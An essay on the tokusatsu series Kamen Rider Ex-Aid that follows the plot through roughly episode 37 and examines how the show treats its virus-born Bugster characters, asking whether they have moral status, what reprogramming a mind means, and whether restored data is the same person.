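# The Bugsters of Kamen Rider Ex-Aid and the series' treatment of digital minds

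## The series and its virus: episodes 1 to 24

*Kamen Rider Ex-Aid* is a Japanese superhero television series in which doctors fight a computer virus that infects people. TV Asahi broadcast its 45 episodes between 2 October 2016 and 27 August 2017. The virus comes from video games, and once it has grown inside a patient, it emerges as a talking video-game character called a Bugster. For roughly the first half of the series, the doctors treat Bugsters the way a surgeon treats a tumour, but later episodes make that attitude increasingly hard to sustain.

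Two ideas from philosophy help readers follow the change. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, and not only because someone else cares about it. Uploading means transferring a person's mind into a computer as data, which may or may not mean that the person survives.

*Tokusatsu* (literally "special filming") is Japanese live-action film and television built on special effects. Kamen Rider ("masked rider"), which began in 1971, is one of its longest-running franchises, and *Ex-Aid*, the 27th series, marked its 45th anniversary. The cast and premise change with each series, but usually someone puts on a belt, turns into an armoured fighter and destroys a monster, whose role in the story is to be defeated. The online SF Encyclopedia's entry *Kamen Rider* describes an earlier hero, Kuuga, who fights his way through a revived tribe that kills humans as a game,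 until he reaches its leader.

Yuya Takahashi wrote every episode of *Ex-Aid*. He had previously written for the anime *Lupin III Part 4* and for television dramas, according to The Tokusatsu Network's *Lupin III Part 4's Yuya Takahashi to Write Kamen Rider Ex-Aid* (2016). He had also written specials for *Kamen Rider Drive*, whose chief producer, Takahito Omori, produced *Ex-Aid* for Toei. *Ex-Aid* was the first Kamen Rider series with a video game theme and, as The Tokusatsu Network's *Kamen Rider Ex-Aid Cast and Story Revealed at Press Conference* (2016) noted, the first with a doctor as its hero. Toei formed the title from "extreme" and "aid" and billed the heroes as "doctors x gamers", according to Pineda's *Kamen Rider Ex-Aid's Cast, Staff, Theme Song Artist Unveiled* (2016).

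The hero is Emu Hojo, a clumsy paediatric intern and brilliant gamer. He joins CR, a hospital unit under the Ministry of Health, where he works and quarrels with three other doctors: the surgeon Hiiro Kagami, the medical examiner Kiriya Kujo, and Taiga Hanaya, a radiologist who has lost his licence. Each becomes a Kamen Rider by pushing a game cartridge, called a Gashat, into his belt. They diagnose patients with a Game Scope, which looks like a stethoscope and, according to Kamen Rider Wiki, projects the result on a holographic screen. In combat, each doctor has a life gauge, as in a fighting game, and dies if it runs out.

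### From infection to complete Bugster

The first patient is a boy, Sota Suyama, who keeps fainting. Emu does not realise how ill Sota is and takes him to the launch of his favourite game, *Mighty Action X*, to cheer him up.

Sota already has the virus. After infection, it lies dormant until stress weakens the patient's immune system, according to the fan-edited Kamen Rider Wiki, which has the fullest account of the life cycle. It then multiplies, and the patient develops Game Disease, which ordinary medicine cannot treat. The virus does not normally spread between people. At the launch event, the multiplying virus forms a huge orange body, called a Bugster Union, around Sota.

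Asuna Karino, who works for the ministry, is keeping a belt for a famous gamer known as M. Emu, who turns out to be M, takes it without permission. In Toei's official synopsis, as translated in The Tokusatsu Network's *Next Time on Kamen Rider Ex-Aid* (2016), he takes on an "operation". He starts at Level 1, a squat, cartoonish form and the only one that can defeat a Union. The series doesn't explain why. One guess, on Kamen Rider Wiki, is that a stronger fighter might injure the patient inside.

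Sota is freed, but he is not cured. The scattered virus gathers into a squad of foot soldiers and Salty, a boss from *Mighty Action X* with a snail-shaped gauntlet on his left arm. Salty will keep living off the boy until destroyed, so Emu goes up to Level 2 and destroys him. Sota then recovers. The makers had planned this division from the start. Two months before the premiere, Pineda (2016) reported in *Toei Reveals Kamen Rider Ex-Aid Series Premiering in October* that Level 1 helps the infected person and Level 2 fights the Bugster.

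Salty lives for a few minutes. Although he is a symptom of an illness, he speaks, and Kamen Rider Wiki records his first words as a remark that "our numbers are still a little low".

If Emu had lost, Sota would have faded away and Salty would have become a Complete Bugster. A Complete Bugster needs no host and can take human form. Others can revive it after it is destroyed, and it may keep the memories of the person it grew from. The vanished person's data ends up in the Proto Gashat, the early version of the game cartridge, that the strain of the virus came from. This becomes important in later episodes, but in the first 24 the characters take the vanished for dead and mourn them.

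If an infected host dies of something else before the disease has run its course, no Bugster appears. This happened to Kiriya's friend Jungo Aihara, who panicked and died in a traffic accident after Kiriya told him he had an incurable infection.

These rules tilt the viewer's sympathy toward the humans, because an ordinary Bugster can go on living only if a human disappears, usually a sympathetic one and often a child. A viewer could believe that Salty's life matters as much as Sota's and still want Emu to win, since Salty is the one doing the killing. The early episodes can therefore leave the moral status of Bugsters largely unaddressed.

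### Where the virus came from

The series changes its account of the virus's origin, and a sequel novel adds to it. The opening episodes present a false version, believed by the public in the story, in which mysterious glitches in ten games under development at a company called Genm Corp. turned into the virus. The blog Go Back to the Past summarised the plot this way while the series was still on air.

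In episode 21 Emu visits the company's former head, Masamune Dan, in prison. Masamune tells him that the virus appeared just after the start of the year 2000, on a laptop belonging to his son Kuroto. This alludes to the year-2000 bug. People worried that computers which stored years as two digits would read "00" as 1900 and fail, though very little happened. In *Ex-Aid* the bug left behind a living virus.

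According to Kamen Rider Wiki, the novel *Mighty Novel X* moves the virus's origin back to 1999 and makes Emu's father, Kiyonaga Hojo, its unwitting creator. Hojo repeatedly simulated the year-2000 problem because he feared its effect on medical equipment. The simulations produced the virus, which escaped onto the internet, where Kuroto found it. Villains Wiki, another fan site, gives the same account, but Kamen Rider Wiki's entry on Salty traces the virus to the year-2000 bug itself and doesn't mention the father. The television account and the novel fit together well enough if the virus began elsewhere and later turned up on Kuroto's laptop.

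By either account, nobody designed the first Bugster virus. Kuroto, who calls himself the "Game Master" and treats the Bugsters as his property, found and bred it.

### A disease to cut out

The medical language continues after the first episode. Asuna compares the virus to a cancer that multiplies until it has taken over the body, and in episode 14 the patient, a doctor named Kazuki Shirakawa, has both cancer and Game Disease and has accepted that he will die. Kamen Rider Wiki's *We're Kamen Riders!* describes Emu's solution as two operations, with Hiiro removing the tumour in theatre while Emu fights the Bugster outside. The editing presents the two jobs as equivalent, and both succeed.

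The doctors' ethical arguments in these episodes are about patients. In episode 5, Emu and Hiiro clash over whether to save the life of an infected thief who has stolen four Gashats, according to Kamen Rider Wiki's *Everyone Gathers for a Clashing Crash!* In episode 8, Taiga captures a Bugster and keeps it as a hostage in his feud with the others. The episode presents this as wrong because it leaves an old man ill. The Riders' methods are playful. The Bugster of episode 4 comes from a racing game, so the Riders take it on in a motorcycle race, as the fan site TV Tropes notes.

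Yet CR has a Bugster on its staff from the first episode. Asuna Karino is the human disguise of Poppy Pipopapo, a character from the rhythm game *DoReMiFa Beat*, who guides the Riders through their fights and nurses the patients afterwards. The series does not reveal until later whom she grew from. If Bugsters are a disease as such, then so is Poppy, even though she helps CR treat it. The first half of the series mostly does not address this problem.

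Defeated Bugsters start to return in episode 11, when Salty reappears at Level 3. This time he comes from another of Emu's patients, Shuhei, a boy who is miserable because his parents' cake shop keeps them busy over Christmas. Anyone with a device called a Bugvisor can collect a defeated Bugster's data and infect somebody else with it. According to TV Tropes, a Bugster dies for good only if nobody saves its data. These returns can still be read in medical terms, since tumours can also recur, and Kamen Rider Wiki likens the stronger second version to a virus that has evolved to resist antibodies.

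The comparison fits Graphite much less well. He grew from Hiiro's girlfriend Saki Momose, whom Taiga failed to save, and he has a human form and opinions of his own. In episode 5, he complains to his friend Parad, another Bugster, that their plan is too slow. The four doctors destroy him in episode 10, but Parad brings him back in episode 24 and the two resume their partnership, so for Graphite, at least, destruction seems more like an interruption than a death.

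In episode 16, a minor Bugster named Revol astonishes Emu by shielding him from an attack. Revol protects him only because the Bugster thrives on the stress that Emu's presence causes its host, the gamer Nico Saiba, who has hated Emu ever since he beat her in a tournament. Parad destroys Revol in one blow for interrupting his game. Two episodes later, Kuroto casually destroys another minor Bugster, Motors, remarking that Bugsters and Riders alike are his pawns, and this time Parad is furious. Parad is also angry about Kuroto's designs on Emu, and his killing of Revol shows that he does not consistently defend Bugster lives. Still, this is one of the few moments in the first half of the series when anyone resents the killing of a Bugster for the Bugster's own sake.

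### Burgermon

In episode 17, from February 2017, attacking the Bugster makes the patient worse. The patient is Tsukuru Koboshi, a Genm Corp. developer who has been working on a hamburger game, *Ju Ju Burger*. His Bugster is Burgermon, a walking hamburger. The Tokusatsu Network's *Next Time on Kamen Rider Ex-Aid* (2017), which credits TV Asahi and Toei for its synopsis, describes Burgermon as behaving "like an adorable child". Emu transforms and attacks as usual, but Koboshi is fond of Burgermon, and the stress of watching him get hit worsens his condition.

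The standard treatment now harms the person it is supposed to cure. Emu has to clear the game by its own rules, which means serving hamburgers to Burgermon. He does this in armour and roller skates, with a ketchup launcher on one arm and a mustard launcher on the other. Koboshi recovers while Burgermon is still alive, and Kamen Rider Wiki lists the case as an exception to the rule that only a Bugster's destruction cures its host.

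This is a small thing in a silly episode, but it removes the excuse that everything before it depended on. If host and Bugster can both live, killing a Bugster no longer automatically counts as defending the patient, and somebody ought to ask each time whether there is another way.

Nobody gets the chance, because Burgermon dies in the same episode protecting Koboshi, who is still grieving in episode 21. TV Tropes singles out the bond between the two and describes a Bugster who wants only to save his host, even at the cost of his own life. Unlike Revol, who guarded the source of his host's misery, Burgermon is about as far from a parasite as a Bugster can get. According to TV Tropes, posts from the time show that a surprising number of viewers hated Kuroto outright, particularly after this episode, and called him the most evil villain in the franchise.

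Episode 17 seems to support only limited conclusions about Bugsters in general. The Japanese title marks Burgermon as nonstandard, and the doctors draw no general lesson from him. In episode 19, Hiiro destroys the next patient's Bugster and everyone is pleased. Burgermon's death is also convenient for the plot, since he would otherwise have needed somewhere to live and some kind of legal standing. The audience seems to have learned something in episode 17 that the characters did not yet act on.

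### Kuroto Dan's game

Kuroto Dan, who runs Genm Corp. and supplies the doctors with their equipment, caused the whole epidemic. Kiriya is the first to work this out, but he gets little thanks for it. In episode 12 Kuroto kills Kiriya, who fades away in front of his friends.

Episode 22 reveals why Kuroto infected Emu with the virus. As a schoolboy, Kuroto was already the star designer at his father's company when Emu, a younger child, sent him a fan letter with game ideas that were better than his own. Furious that anyone else should have such talent, Kuroto sent Emu a demo game carrying the virus, an act TV Tropes classes as petty evil. Emu became the first person to have Game Disease and carried it for a decade without knowing.

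Kuroto waited for the virus to mature. In 2010, by Kamen Rider Wiki's dating, Emu won a tournament, and Kuroto had researchers at the Next Genome Institute abduct him and operate on him to harvest the virus. The operation released Parad, the first Bugster, who later episodes reveal is part of Emu's own history. The researchers caught the virus and died. A year later, Kuroto put the harvested virus into ten prototype games and let it infect their testers, causing the first mass outbreak, known as Zero Day. Saki Momose was among the victims, and Taiga lost his licence for failing to save her. Masamune went to prison for his son Kuroto's crime, though he had hidden reasons for allowing it.

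Afterwards the Ministry of Health and the hospital set up CR, and Kuroto helped to design the belts and cartridges its doctors would fight with. The doctors save patients by defeating Bugsters, and each defeat gives Kuroto data for the game he is building, *Kamen Rider Chronicle*, in which ordinary people are to fight for their lives. He needs strong Bugsters and competent doctors, and he does not care which of them die. In episode 11 he collects data from his own death and uses it to make a cartridge, Dangerous Zombie, that leaves him practically immortal.

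The other doctors hide Emu's infection from him because stress brings on the disease. In episode 18 Kuroto tells him, expecting the shock to kill him, and Emu's body starts to dissolve into light. He recovers, but wakes as a colder person who likes games and doesn't care about patients. Hiiro concludes that the virus has always been the "genius gamer" side of Emu. Hiiro tries to operate, but no Bugster comes out. By episode 20 Emu is afraid to transform in case he can't come back as himself.

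Emu gets his nerve back, and soon has to decide what to do about Kuroto. In episode 22, Kuroto turns up infected. Ministry officials want to take him away, but Emu insists that a man with Game Disease is a patient. He treats Kuroto and says he cannot hold a grudge against someone in his care. Kuroto had infected himself to gain time. He collects the data from his cure, laughs at Emu and wrecks his belt.

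After Kiriya's death, Hiiro finds a way to stop Kuroto on Kiriya's laptop, a program called Reprogramming that can rewrite a Bugster's code. Koboshi's team at Genm Corp. loads it into a blank cartridge, which fails when Taiga tries it. Hiiro reasons that Emu can make it work because he carries the original strain of the virus, and Emu does so in episode 23. This creates a new game, *Maximum Mighty X*, and gives Emu a new form at Level 99. He uses it to rewrite Dangerous Zombie and make Kuroto mortal again.

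Up to this point, a doctor facing a Bugster had to destroy it or lose the patient, with Burgermon the only exception. Reprogramming makes it possible to change the Bugster instead. But it is first used as a weapon against a human villain, so the series does not yet address the awkward question of what it would mean for a thinking Bugster to have someone else edit its mind.

Emu stops fighting when Kuroto's life gauge is nearly empty, telling Taiga that he is a doctor first and will not take a life. Kuroto escapes and infects a crowd to get the last of his data. Emu beats him again and removes the antibody that protected him from the virus, which also leaves him unable to transform. Parad then gives Kuroto a lethal dose of the virus, and he dies of the disease he had spread. Emu, who had been trying to save him, goes up to the hospital roof and cries. According to TV Tropes, Emu had admired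 Kuroto as a boy and sent him drawings.

Nobody on that roof cries for Salty or Graphite. Parad takes Kuroto's Bugvisor and the Dangerous Zombie cartridge, and in episode 24 he revives them along with the other defeated Bugsters so they can finish *Kamen Rider Chronicle* for themselves.

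## The Bugsters take over the game: episodes 25 to 31

Episode 25, from April 2017, begins with what looks like another mass outbreak, as CR gets one emergency call after another. Emu reaches his patient, a young man named Tenma, at a construction site. Before Emu can treat him, Tenma takes out his own Gashat, transforms and runs off to fight Salty. When he arrives, a crowd of people in identical armour is already there.

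The Ride-Players are customers of *Kamen Rider Chronicle*, which Genm Corp. now sells in shops. Parad finished developing the game, which Kuroto had started, with help from Graphite and Lovrica, a Bugster from the dating simulation *Toki Meki Crisis*. Lovrica runs Genm under the name Ren Amagasaki, and the company's share price has risen sharply.

### The rules of Kamen Rider Chronicle

The commercial offers ordinary people the chance to become heroes. According to Kamen Rider Wiki's *Start the New Game!*, players fight Bugsters in the real world and collect trophies from 13 bosses to unlock a final boss. Playing also gives them Game Disease. Beating the right Bugster cures it, so they have a strong reason to continue. Tenma insists on curing himself this way.

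Each player has only one life. A player named Tsuji, who had begun by asking for a tutorial, learns this after Parad beats him. When he tries to restart his cartridge, he begins to disappear. Poppy, now the game's cheerful navigator, only then announces that players who lose will die.

The game also makes the doctors targets. Poppy tells the players that Kamen Riders are rare characters who drop special items when defeated, and the players immediately turn on Emu and Hiiro. Later a group of them knocks Emu out of his transformation and steals his Gashat cartridges. This puts Emu in the position of the bosses he spent 24 episodes hunting for their Gashats. The rules also forbid the doctors from treating players. Kamen Rider Wiki's *Poppy Pipopapo* quotes Poppy as saying, "Doctors aren't allowed to save or help anyone."

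Parad tells Emu that *Kamen Rider Chronicle* is meant for Bugsters to defeat humans. He says it is now the Bugsters' turn, as a disease, to hunt people to extinction.

In episode 26, the Ministry of Health bans and recalls the game, according to The Tokusatsu Network. The government also suspends CR because players attack the Riders wherever they appear. Lovrica gets around the ban in episode 27 by announcing that everyone who has vanished will come back once somebody beats the final boss. After that, some people play to bring back someone they have lost rather than for thrills. One woman wants her boyfriend back, and another, in episode 31, wants her son. Hiiro dismisses the promise as a lie to attract customers, but Emu wonders if it might be true.

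### The Bugsters' case

Parad has grounds for complaint. Kuroto called the Bugsters his pawns and destroyed them whenever it suited him. BreezeWiki's *Parado*, a mirror of a fan wiki article, attributes Parad's contempt for humanity to this treatment.

The premise of the series strengthens the complaint. A boss in a video game exists so that somebody can enjoy beating it. By episode 25 Salty has died twice in that role, and each time the doctors counted it a success because they had saved a patient. A Bugster could fairly reply that this assumes the patient's life is worth more than his own, and that no human ever asked him. *Kamen Rider Chronicle* puts humans in Salty's position, and anyone who finds that monstrous needs to explain why it was acceptable to treat Bugsters that way.

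One explanation is that the doctors were defending people from an attack. A young Bugster might also claim self-defence, but Graphite and Parad can't, because neither needed Tsuji to die. Graphite no longer needs a host, and Parad has lived apart from his for six years.

The Bugsters' claim to play fair is weaker still. According to BreezeWiki, Parad dislikes unfairness and has a code of honour based on the rules of games. Lovrica, at least, is bound by the rules of his own genre. He fights with charm and beats three Riders at once, but when Nico calls him lame, he takes a critical hit and flies off. Parad, however, fights at Level 50 against six beginners who haven't been told they have only one life each. The Bugsters risk much less than their opponents because Parad can revive Graphite as often as he needs to, according to TV Tropes, and they remain confident of this until episode 32.

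Parad and Graphite don't want quite the same thing, either. Graphite is loyal to the Bugsters as a people. He behaves much as the boss of a dragon-hunting game should, as a powerful enemy who is there to defeat the hero, and he seems content with the part. When Parad has Emu at his mercy in episode 29, Graphite urges him to finish Emu off. Parad refuses, saying that he has to deal with Emu himself. He seems to value the war mostly as a way to get a good match. TV Tropes goes further and gives his wish to fight Emu as the sole reason he started the incident, which would mean that players are dying to give him an opponent. That is hard to reconcile with his talk of extinction in episode 25, although he could have wanted both.

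### Poppy's test

The Bugsters' treatment of Poppy also weakens their case, because they resent having been Kuroto's tools but reset the memory of one of their own when they needed a mascot. In episode 24, Lovrica recruits her to sing the game's theme song and brings her under his control. Two episodes later, Parad tells Emu that they reset her memory rather than hypnotizing her, and claims that her real purpose at CR was always to collect data for them. She is still bubbly, but people's suffering no longer bothers her, and she now fights the doctors as a Kamen Rider herself.

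At the end of episode 27, Taiga and Nico make up after a quarrel. Poppy smiles and says "thank goodness", and Emu notices. He takes this as a sign that she still remembers who she was or, in The Tokusatsu Network's account, that she still has a conscience.

In episode 28 he uses Reprogramming on her during a fight. This undoes the Bugsters' work, but it also gives her memories that belong to the woman she grew from. Graphite, who carries Saki's memories, explains to her what is happening. Parad tells her that Bugsters are the scourge of humanity and exist only to beat humans in the game.

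Poppy is also one of the game's bosses. People have caught her strain of the virus, and the only known cure is to destroy her. Emu tells his colleagues that he wants to save both her and the patient. Hiiro reminds him that she has already taken a life, because a human disappeared so that she could be born.

Hiiro, Taiga and Nico attack Poppy, who does not defend herself. Emu, who is fighting Parad nearby, climbs out of his armour, leaves it holding Parad, and gets between Poppy and the others. She tells him to let them continue, or she will destroy humanity. He drops the rest of his transformation, holds her weapon to his own heart and tells her to prove it, but she can't. She says all she wants is to play her game. Emu promises that they will, and the patient recovers. Taiga guesses that Emu cleared the game by making her smile, much as he had won over Burgermon.

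Emu gives Poppy two reasons not to blame herself, according to Kamen Rider Wiki. She is not at fault for how she came into the world, and she has helped him save countless lives as a nurse. The first is a good reason, because Poppy didn't exist until her host vanished and so couldn't have chosen how she came into being. Her nursing is a weaker reason, because saving strangers doesn't normally make up for a killing, and there is nothing to make up for if Poppy never killed anyone.

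Emu can answer the charge that Poppy is a murderer by saying that she did not choose to grow from her host. He may not like that the same defence applies to Graphite, who did not choose to grow from Saki. Hiiro can therefore hold Graphite responsible only for what Graphite has done since.

Emu handles the question of the patient much less well. When he steps in front of Poppy, he says the others can't destroy her even though destroying her is the only cure. Burgermon gave him some reason to hope for another way, but he does not have one yet, so he is a doctor withholding the only known treatment from a sick person to protect a friend. The episode avoids Hiiro's objection on this point by having the patient get better after Poppy smiles, so Emu never has to say whose life comes first when he can save only one of them.

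The test is also flawed because Emu has only recently rewritten Poppy's code when he asks her to show that she can't kill him. If he removed her willingness to kill, his editing explains why she doesn't fire.

Some of the evidence holds despite this. She said "thank goodness" before he had changed her code, when the Bugsters' version of her was supposed to be in control. She had also worked at CR for years without anyone needing to correct her. Reprogramming doesn't seem to have made her simply devoted to humans either, since she afterwards calls herself their enemy and invites them to destroy her.

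There is no unedited Poppy to compare her with. Kuroto designed the character, the Bugsters reset her, and Emu changed her back into the person he remembered without asking her. When she lowers the weapon, she is acting in character, which is probably all the freedom a test like this could show. Humans don't choose their characters either, but their friends rarely restore those characters by force, as Emu did with Poppy.

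### The playmate

Parad has been trying to get Emu to play with him for half the series. When he sees Emu promise Poppy a game, he loses patience and enters Emu's body. The possessed Emu transforms into Para-DX, Parad's own armoured form, overwhelms Hiiro and Taiga, and announces, in The Tokusatsu Network's words, "I quit being a doctor".

In episode 29 Parad takes Emu to a park and reveals that he is Emu's own Bugster. Emu had been a lonely boy who wanted a friend to play games with, and after Kuroto's demo disc infected him, that wish shaped the virus into Parad, who grew up inside him and became the champion gamer "M". Under Parad's influence, Emu drifted away from his plan to be a doctor, until the operation at the Next Genome Institute separated the two. Nico realises that it was Parad who beat her in the tournament, using Emu's body, and that she has spent six years blaming the wrong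 person.

Parad also turns out to have saved Emu's life. According to TV Tropes, when Emu began to dissolve in episode 18, Parad entered his body and took the stress away. The same page describes Parad as literal-minded. Emu wanted somebody to play games with as a child, so Parad plays games with him, and he lacks the empathy to see why the adult Emu objects. Parad concludes from all this, "Emu, you are... me," as quoted in Villains Wiki's *Parado*.

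There is some basis for saying this. When Emu first used a cartridge to split into two bodies, in episode 14, he decided that both were himself. Now Parad uses the same cartridge to take over one of the two bodies while Emu keeps the other. Their histories also overlap. Emu remembers the match against Nico, though Parad was in control at the time, so which of them won it depends on whether memory or control determines who did something. Their bodies overlap too. Emu can transform only because he still carries traces of Parad's virus, and when he attacks Parad with Reprogramming, he accidentally transfers some of his own DNA to him. This lets Parad use a belt made for humans, and he promptly reaches Level 99.

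Parad's wish for a playmate makes sense only if he and Emu are two people, and they behave like two people. They want different things, they argue, and for six years each had a life the other did not share. Parad is not consistent about this. In the park he treats himself and Emu as one, but in episode 30, when he is winning, he boasts that he is the real M and that nobody can defeat the original. They seem more like two people who began as one and never fully separated. This is an awkward diagnosis for a doctor, because the thing making Emu ill is also part of his past and, by now, someone with a life of his own.

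Emu still won't fight Parad properly. According to The Tokusatsu Network, Parad concludes that Emu will fight to save somebody else but not himself, so he tries to kill Poppy. He does this just after promising to change the Bugsters' fate.

### Ninety-nine lives

Poppy wants to repay Emu by getting Parad out of him. Her host's memories lead her to Kuroto's old office, where she finds a hidden belt, a black prototype of the *Mighty Action X* cartridge, and a manual for "Level 0", a power that suppresses the virus. The game stalls on its loading screen, so she walks into the screen. Inside, she meets a foot soldier unlike the others, which turns out to contain Kuroto's data. She gives it the belt and the cartridge, and Kuroto, whom Parad killed in episode 23, comes back as a Bugster.

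He arrives just as Parad is about to finish Emu off in the ruins of the Next Genome Institute. Parad tries to escape into Emu's body again, but Level 0 blocks him and he has to leave alone.

In episode 31 Parad kills Kuroto for the second time. Kuroto fades away, then rises unharmed from a purple pipe behind Parad and explains that the cartridge gives him 99 lives. According to TV Tropes, he has 97 left by the end of the episode. He also insists that everyone call him Shin Kuroto Dan ("shin" means "new").

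The others doubt that he is the real Kuroto. He has the dead man's knowledge and vanity, but for some time after his death only stored data remained of him, and each new life starts only when the previous body has gone. He may be one man who keeps coming back, or a line of copies, each of whom dies for good believing that he will return. His memories would be the same either way. Kuroto evidently believes that he is the same man each time, since he takes little care to avoid dying.

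Emu tells Kuroto that he can't cooperate with someone who treats life as a game. When Parad, tired of Poppy siding with humans, tries to delete her, Kuroto pushes her out of the way and takes the blast. Emu decides that Kuroto is trying to atone and agrees to fight beside him, though he will never forgive him. Emu's reading is generous, since Kuroto had 98 lives when he made this sacrifice, and he scolds Parad for trying to eliminate something he had created, as if Poppy were his property.

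Kuroto may have had another reason for making *Kamen Rider Chronicle*. Poppy has remembered that her host was his mother, Sakurako Dan, a terminally ill patient who disappeared from the hospital six years earlier and left no record of her death. Kuroto had infected her with the virus, and Poppy was born as she vanished. Poppy believes that he made the game to preserve his mother's data and save her. He denies this and says that he made it to preserve his own genius. BreezeWiki supports Poppy's explanation, and TV Tropes points out that a single hug from her reminds him of his mother. Poppy also tells Kuroto that he is in a way her father.

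Sakurako's story also weakens Hiiro's accusation in episode 28 that Poppy took a life. Sakurako was already dying of an illness, and Kuroto decided to infect her. This makes Poppy less to blame, but Emu did not know it when he defended her, so it does not strengthen his argument.

Kuroto defends everything else by saying that the vanished are not gone. He had completed a system that saves their data and lets them "continue", as The Tokusatsu Network puts it, like a player returning to a saved game. He tells Hiiro that their data is in the Proto Gashats and that winning *Kamen Rider Chronicle* could bring them back. If so, Lovrica's sales pitch was at least partly true.

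Kuroto is the best evidence for his claim, since he was data and is now walking around. But he had a special cartridge prepared, and he came back as a Bugster. Tsuji made no such preparations. Being saved as data also doesn't give a person much of a life in the meantime. If Kuroto is right, the people he took on Zero Day are his prisoners and not dead, which is better for their families but does little to excuse him.

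His explanation also implies that a Bugster with a dead person's memories is not that person. Graphite remembers being Saki, but her own data is somewhere else, and destroying him would not destroy her. Hiiro had started hoping to get Saki back even before he heard this. Earlier in the episode, he told the others he had an operation to perform, slipped out of the hospital by another door and beat Motors for the trophy. He had called Lovrica's promise a lie, but he was now playing *Kamen Rider Chronicle* for the same reason as the woman who wanted her son back.

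## Masamune Dan and the ownership of lives: episodes 32 to 45

In episode 32, from May 2017, the doctors rescue a Ride-Player from Parad, Graphite and Lovrica. When his armour disappears, he turns out to be Haima Kagami, Hiiro's father and the director of the hospital. He has been playing *Kamen Rider Chronicle* to win Saki back for his son, but he has caught Lovrica's strain of the virus, and he begs the others not to tell the ministry.

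The doctors now hold nine of the thirteen trophies. The last four belong to Lovrica, Graphite and Parad, who counts twice because he has two forms. Collecting all thirteen would summon the final boss, Gamedeus, and Kuroto says only a fighter called Kamen Rider Cronus can defeat him. To become Cronus, a person must be immune to every strain of the virus.

Kuroto's father, Masamune Dan, has that immunity because he deliberately infected himself sixteen years earlier. He went to prison for Zero Day in his son's place and waited there while Kuroto, and then the Bugsters, built the game he wanted. In episode 32 the authorities clear and release him. He returns to his old desk and takes control of Genm Corp., where the staff beg him to save them from Lovrica's management. He also secretly takes the Proto Gashats, which hold the data of the people who vanished on Zero Day, from the Ministry of Health.

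Masamune then interrupts the battle that was meant to be decisive. According to Fandom's scene-by-scene account, *Judgment Received!*, he walks between the fighters, addresses them by the names of their cartridges and declares the match void because the game is too valuable to end so early. He thanks Kuroto and the Bugsters for finishing the game for him and says that, as the founder of Genm Corp., he owns all its products.

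As Cronus, Masamune can stop time with a power called Pause. He beats the Riders in an instant, then freezes the three Bugsters. He tells the motionless Lovrica that *Toki Meki Crisis* has lost its value and is discontinued, then strikes him and restarts time. Lovrica fades away, and Haima is cured. Graphite tries to revive Lovrica in the usual way, but nothing happens. Masamune explains that anyone he kills during a Pause stays dead.

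### Discontinued

Until Lovrica's death, Parad could treat defeat as part of the game, because somebody would always bring the loser back. He takes the death badly, and his situation gets worse in episode 33. Masamune tells the Riders and Bugsters that they are precious products and that he wishes them no harm, provided they obey him. He then erases Salty from the game's program as a goodwill gesture to Emu, which cures the patient Emu has just rescued. According to BreezeWiki, Parad curls up in terror after Masamune reminds the Bugsters that he can do the same to them.

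Haima and the other patient recover just as they would have if Emu had won the fight, but it is hard to watch Lovrica's friends try to revive him and think of what Masamune did as good medicine. It would be the best treatment yet if Bugsters were only a disease. Salty has repeatedly come back to infect new people, and a doctor who could permanently remove a recurring tumour would not hesitate.

Some of the difference is that Masamune killed Lovrica permanently, whereas the Bugsters the doctors defeated turned out to be able to return. The doctors deserve little credit for that, since Emu had no idea in episode 1 that Salty could come back. Lovrica's inability to fight back makes Masamune look like a coward, but it doesn't matter much to the comparison, because a tumour can't fight back against a surgeon either.

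The reasons for the killings matter more. A doctor destroys a Bugster to keep a patient from vanishing, so he has a reason to stop if he can save the patient another way, as Emu did with Burgermon and Poppy. Masamune kills Lovrica because he sees him as a product that has lost its value, and Haima's recovery is a side effect. Lovrica could not have protected himself by helping Haima. Masamune applies the same reasoning to humans, whom he counts as products once they play his game.

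This distinguishes the doctors from Masamune, but they aren't blameless. Earlier in the same battle, Emu uses Reprogramming to delete the "Lovely Girls", the female Bugsters who surround and protect Lovrica. It is unclear how much of a mind they have, and nobody tries to find out or mourns them.

### The end of medicine

In episode 35 Masamune tells Hiiro that he means to use the game to control its players' lives so completely that medicine becomes obsolete, and to take over the world that way. People who have vanished survive as encrypted data, which only his master copy of the *Kamen Rider Chronicle* cartridge can unlock. If everyone played, he could decide who came back from death and on what terms.

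Part of this should appeal to a doctor, since a machine that could restore the dead would do more good than any hospital, even if it put doctors out of work. But Masamune has no interest in restoring people generally, because their absence sells the game. Haima plays because Saki is gone. In episode 37 her father, Kazuo Momose, plays for the same reason and also falls ill. Each person who vanishes leaves relatives with a reason to buy the game, and some of those relatives will vanish too.

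In episode 36, Genm Corp. announces an event at which players can fight Cronus for the power to finish the game and revive the lost. Masamune privately admits that the event is a trap to bring more players into his custody and make the game more popular. He is also negotiating to sell the game worldwide.

### Saki and Kiriya

Hiiro is the customer Masamune most wants. In episode 33, Masamune offers him Saki, and Hiiro changes sides. Hiiro stops Emu from rewriting Masamune's DNA and taking away his powers.

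An episode later, Masamune produces Saki's body from her Proto Gashat. She smiles emptily and repeats the last words she said before she vanished, according to TV Tropes' *Tear Jerker / Kamen Rider Ex-Aid*. Hiiro cries, then demands an explanation. Masamune says he can also restore her memories and personality, but Hiiro must do more work for him first. To prove it, he brings back Kiriya, whom Kuroto killed in episode 12.

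Kiriya returns as a Bugster with his memory intact and a new armoured form, and he fights for Masamune. He tells Emu that *Kamen Rider Chronicle* has changed the rules of life and that the world no longer needs doctors. Emu concludes that Masamune must have rewritten his friend's mind and uses Reprogramming to try to change it back. Kiriya smiles as if it had worked, then kicks Emu into the water. He explains that nobody rewrote him and that he is working for Masamune by choice.

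Kiriya is only pretending to be loyal to Masamune. He whispers something to Emu during the fight, and he tricks Masamune into giving up the Hyper Muteki cartridge, which makes Emu invincible when Kiriya hands it to him in episode 36. He has also stolen back most of the Proto Gashats. Emu's diagnosis was still a mistake, and an uncomfortable one after what he did to Poppy. Unlike Poppy, who really had lost her memory, Kiriya only appeared to disagree with Emu, and Emu's first response was to reprogram him.

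Kiriya's deception is good evidence that his will survived. He fools the man who restored him, and he still holds his own murder against Kuroto. Nobody at CR seems to doubt for long that he is Kiriya. Like Kuroto, he could be a copy of a man who died. Even so, he would have friends and plans of his own, and killing him would still be murder.

Saki's case is only weak evidence against the idea that data can be a person, because Masamune may be withholding part of her file. It does suggest that having her body isn't enough to make someone Saki. Her memories aren't enough either, since Graphite has them and is not Saki. In episode 34, Hiiro has therefore still lost her, although one character has her face and another has her past. Kiriya has his own body, memories and character, which may be why his return is much more convincing.

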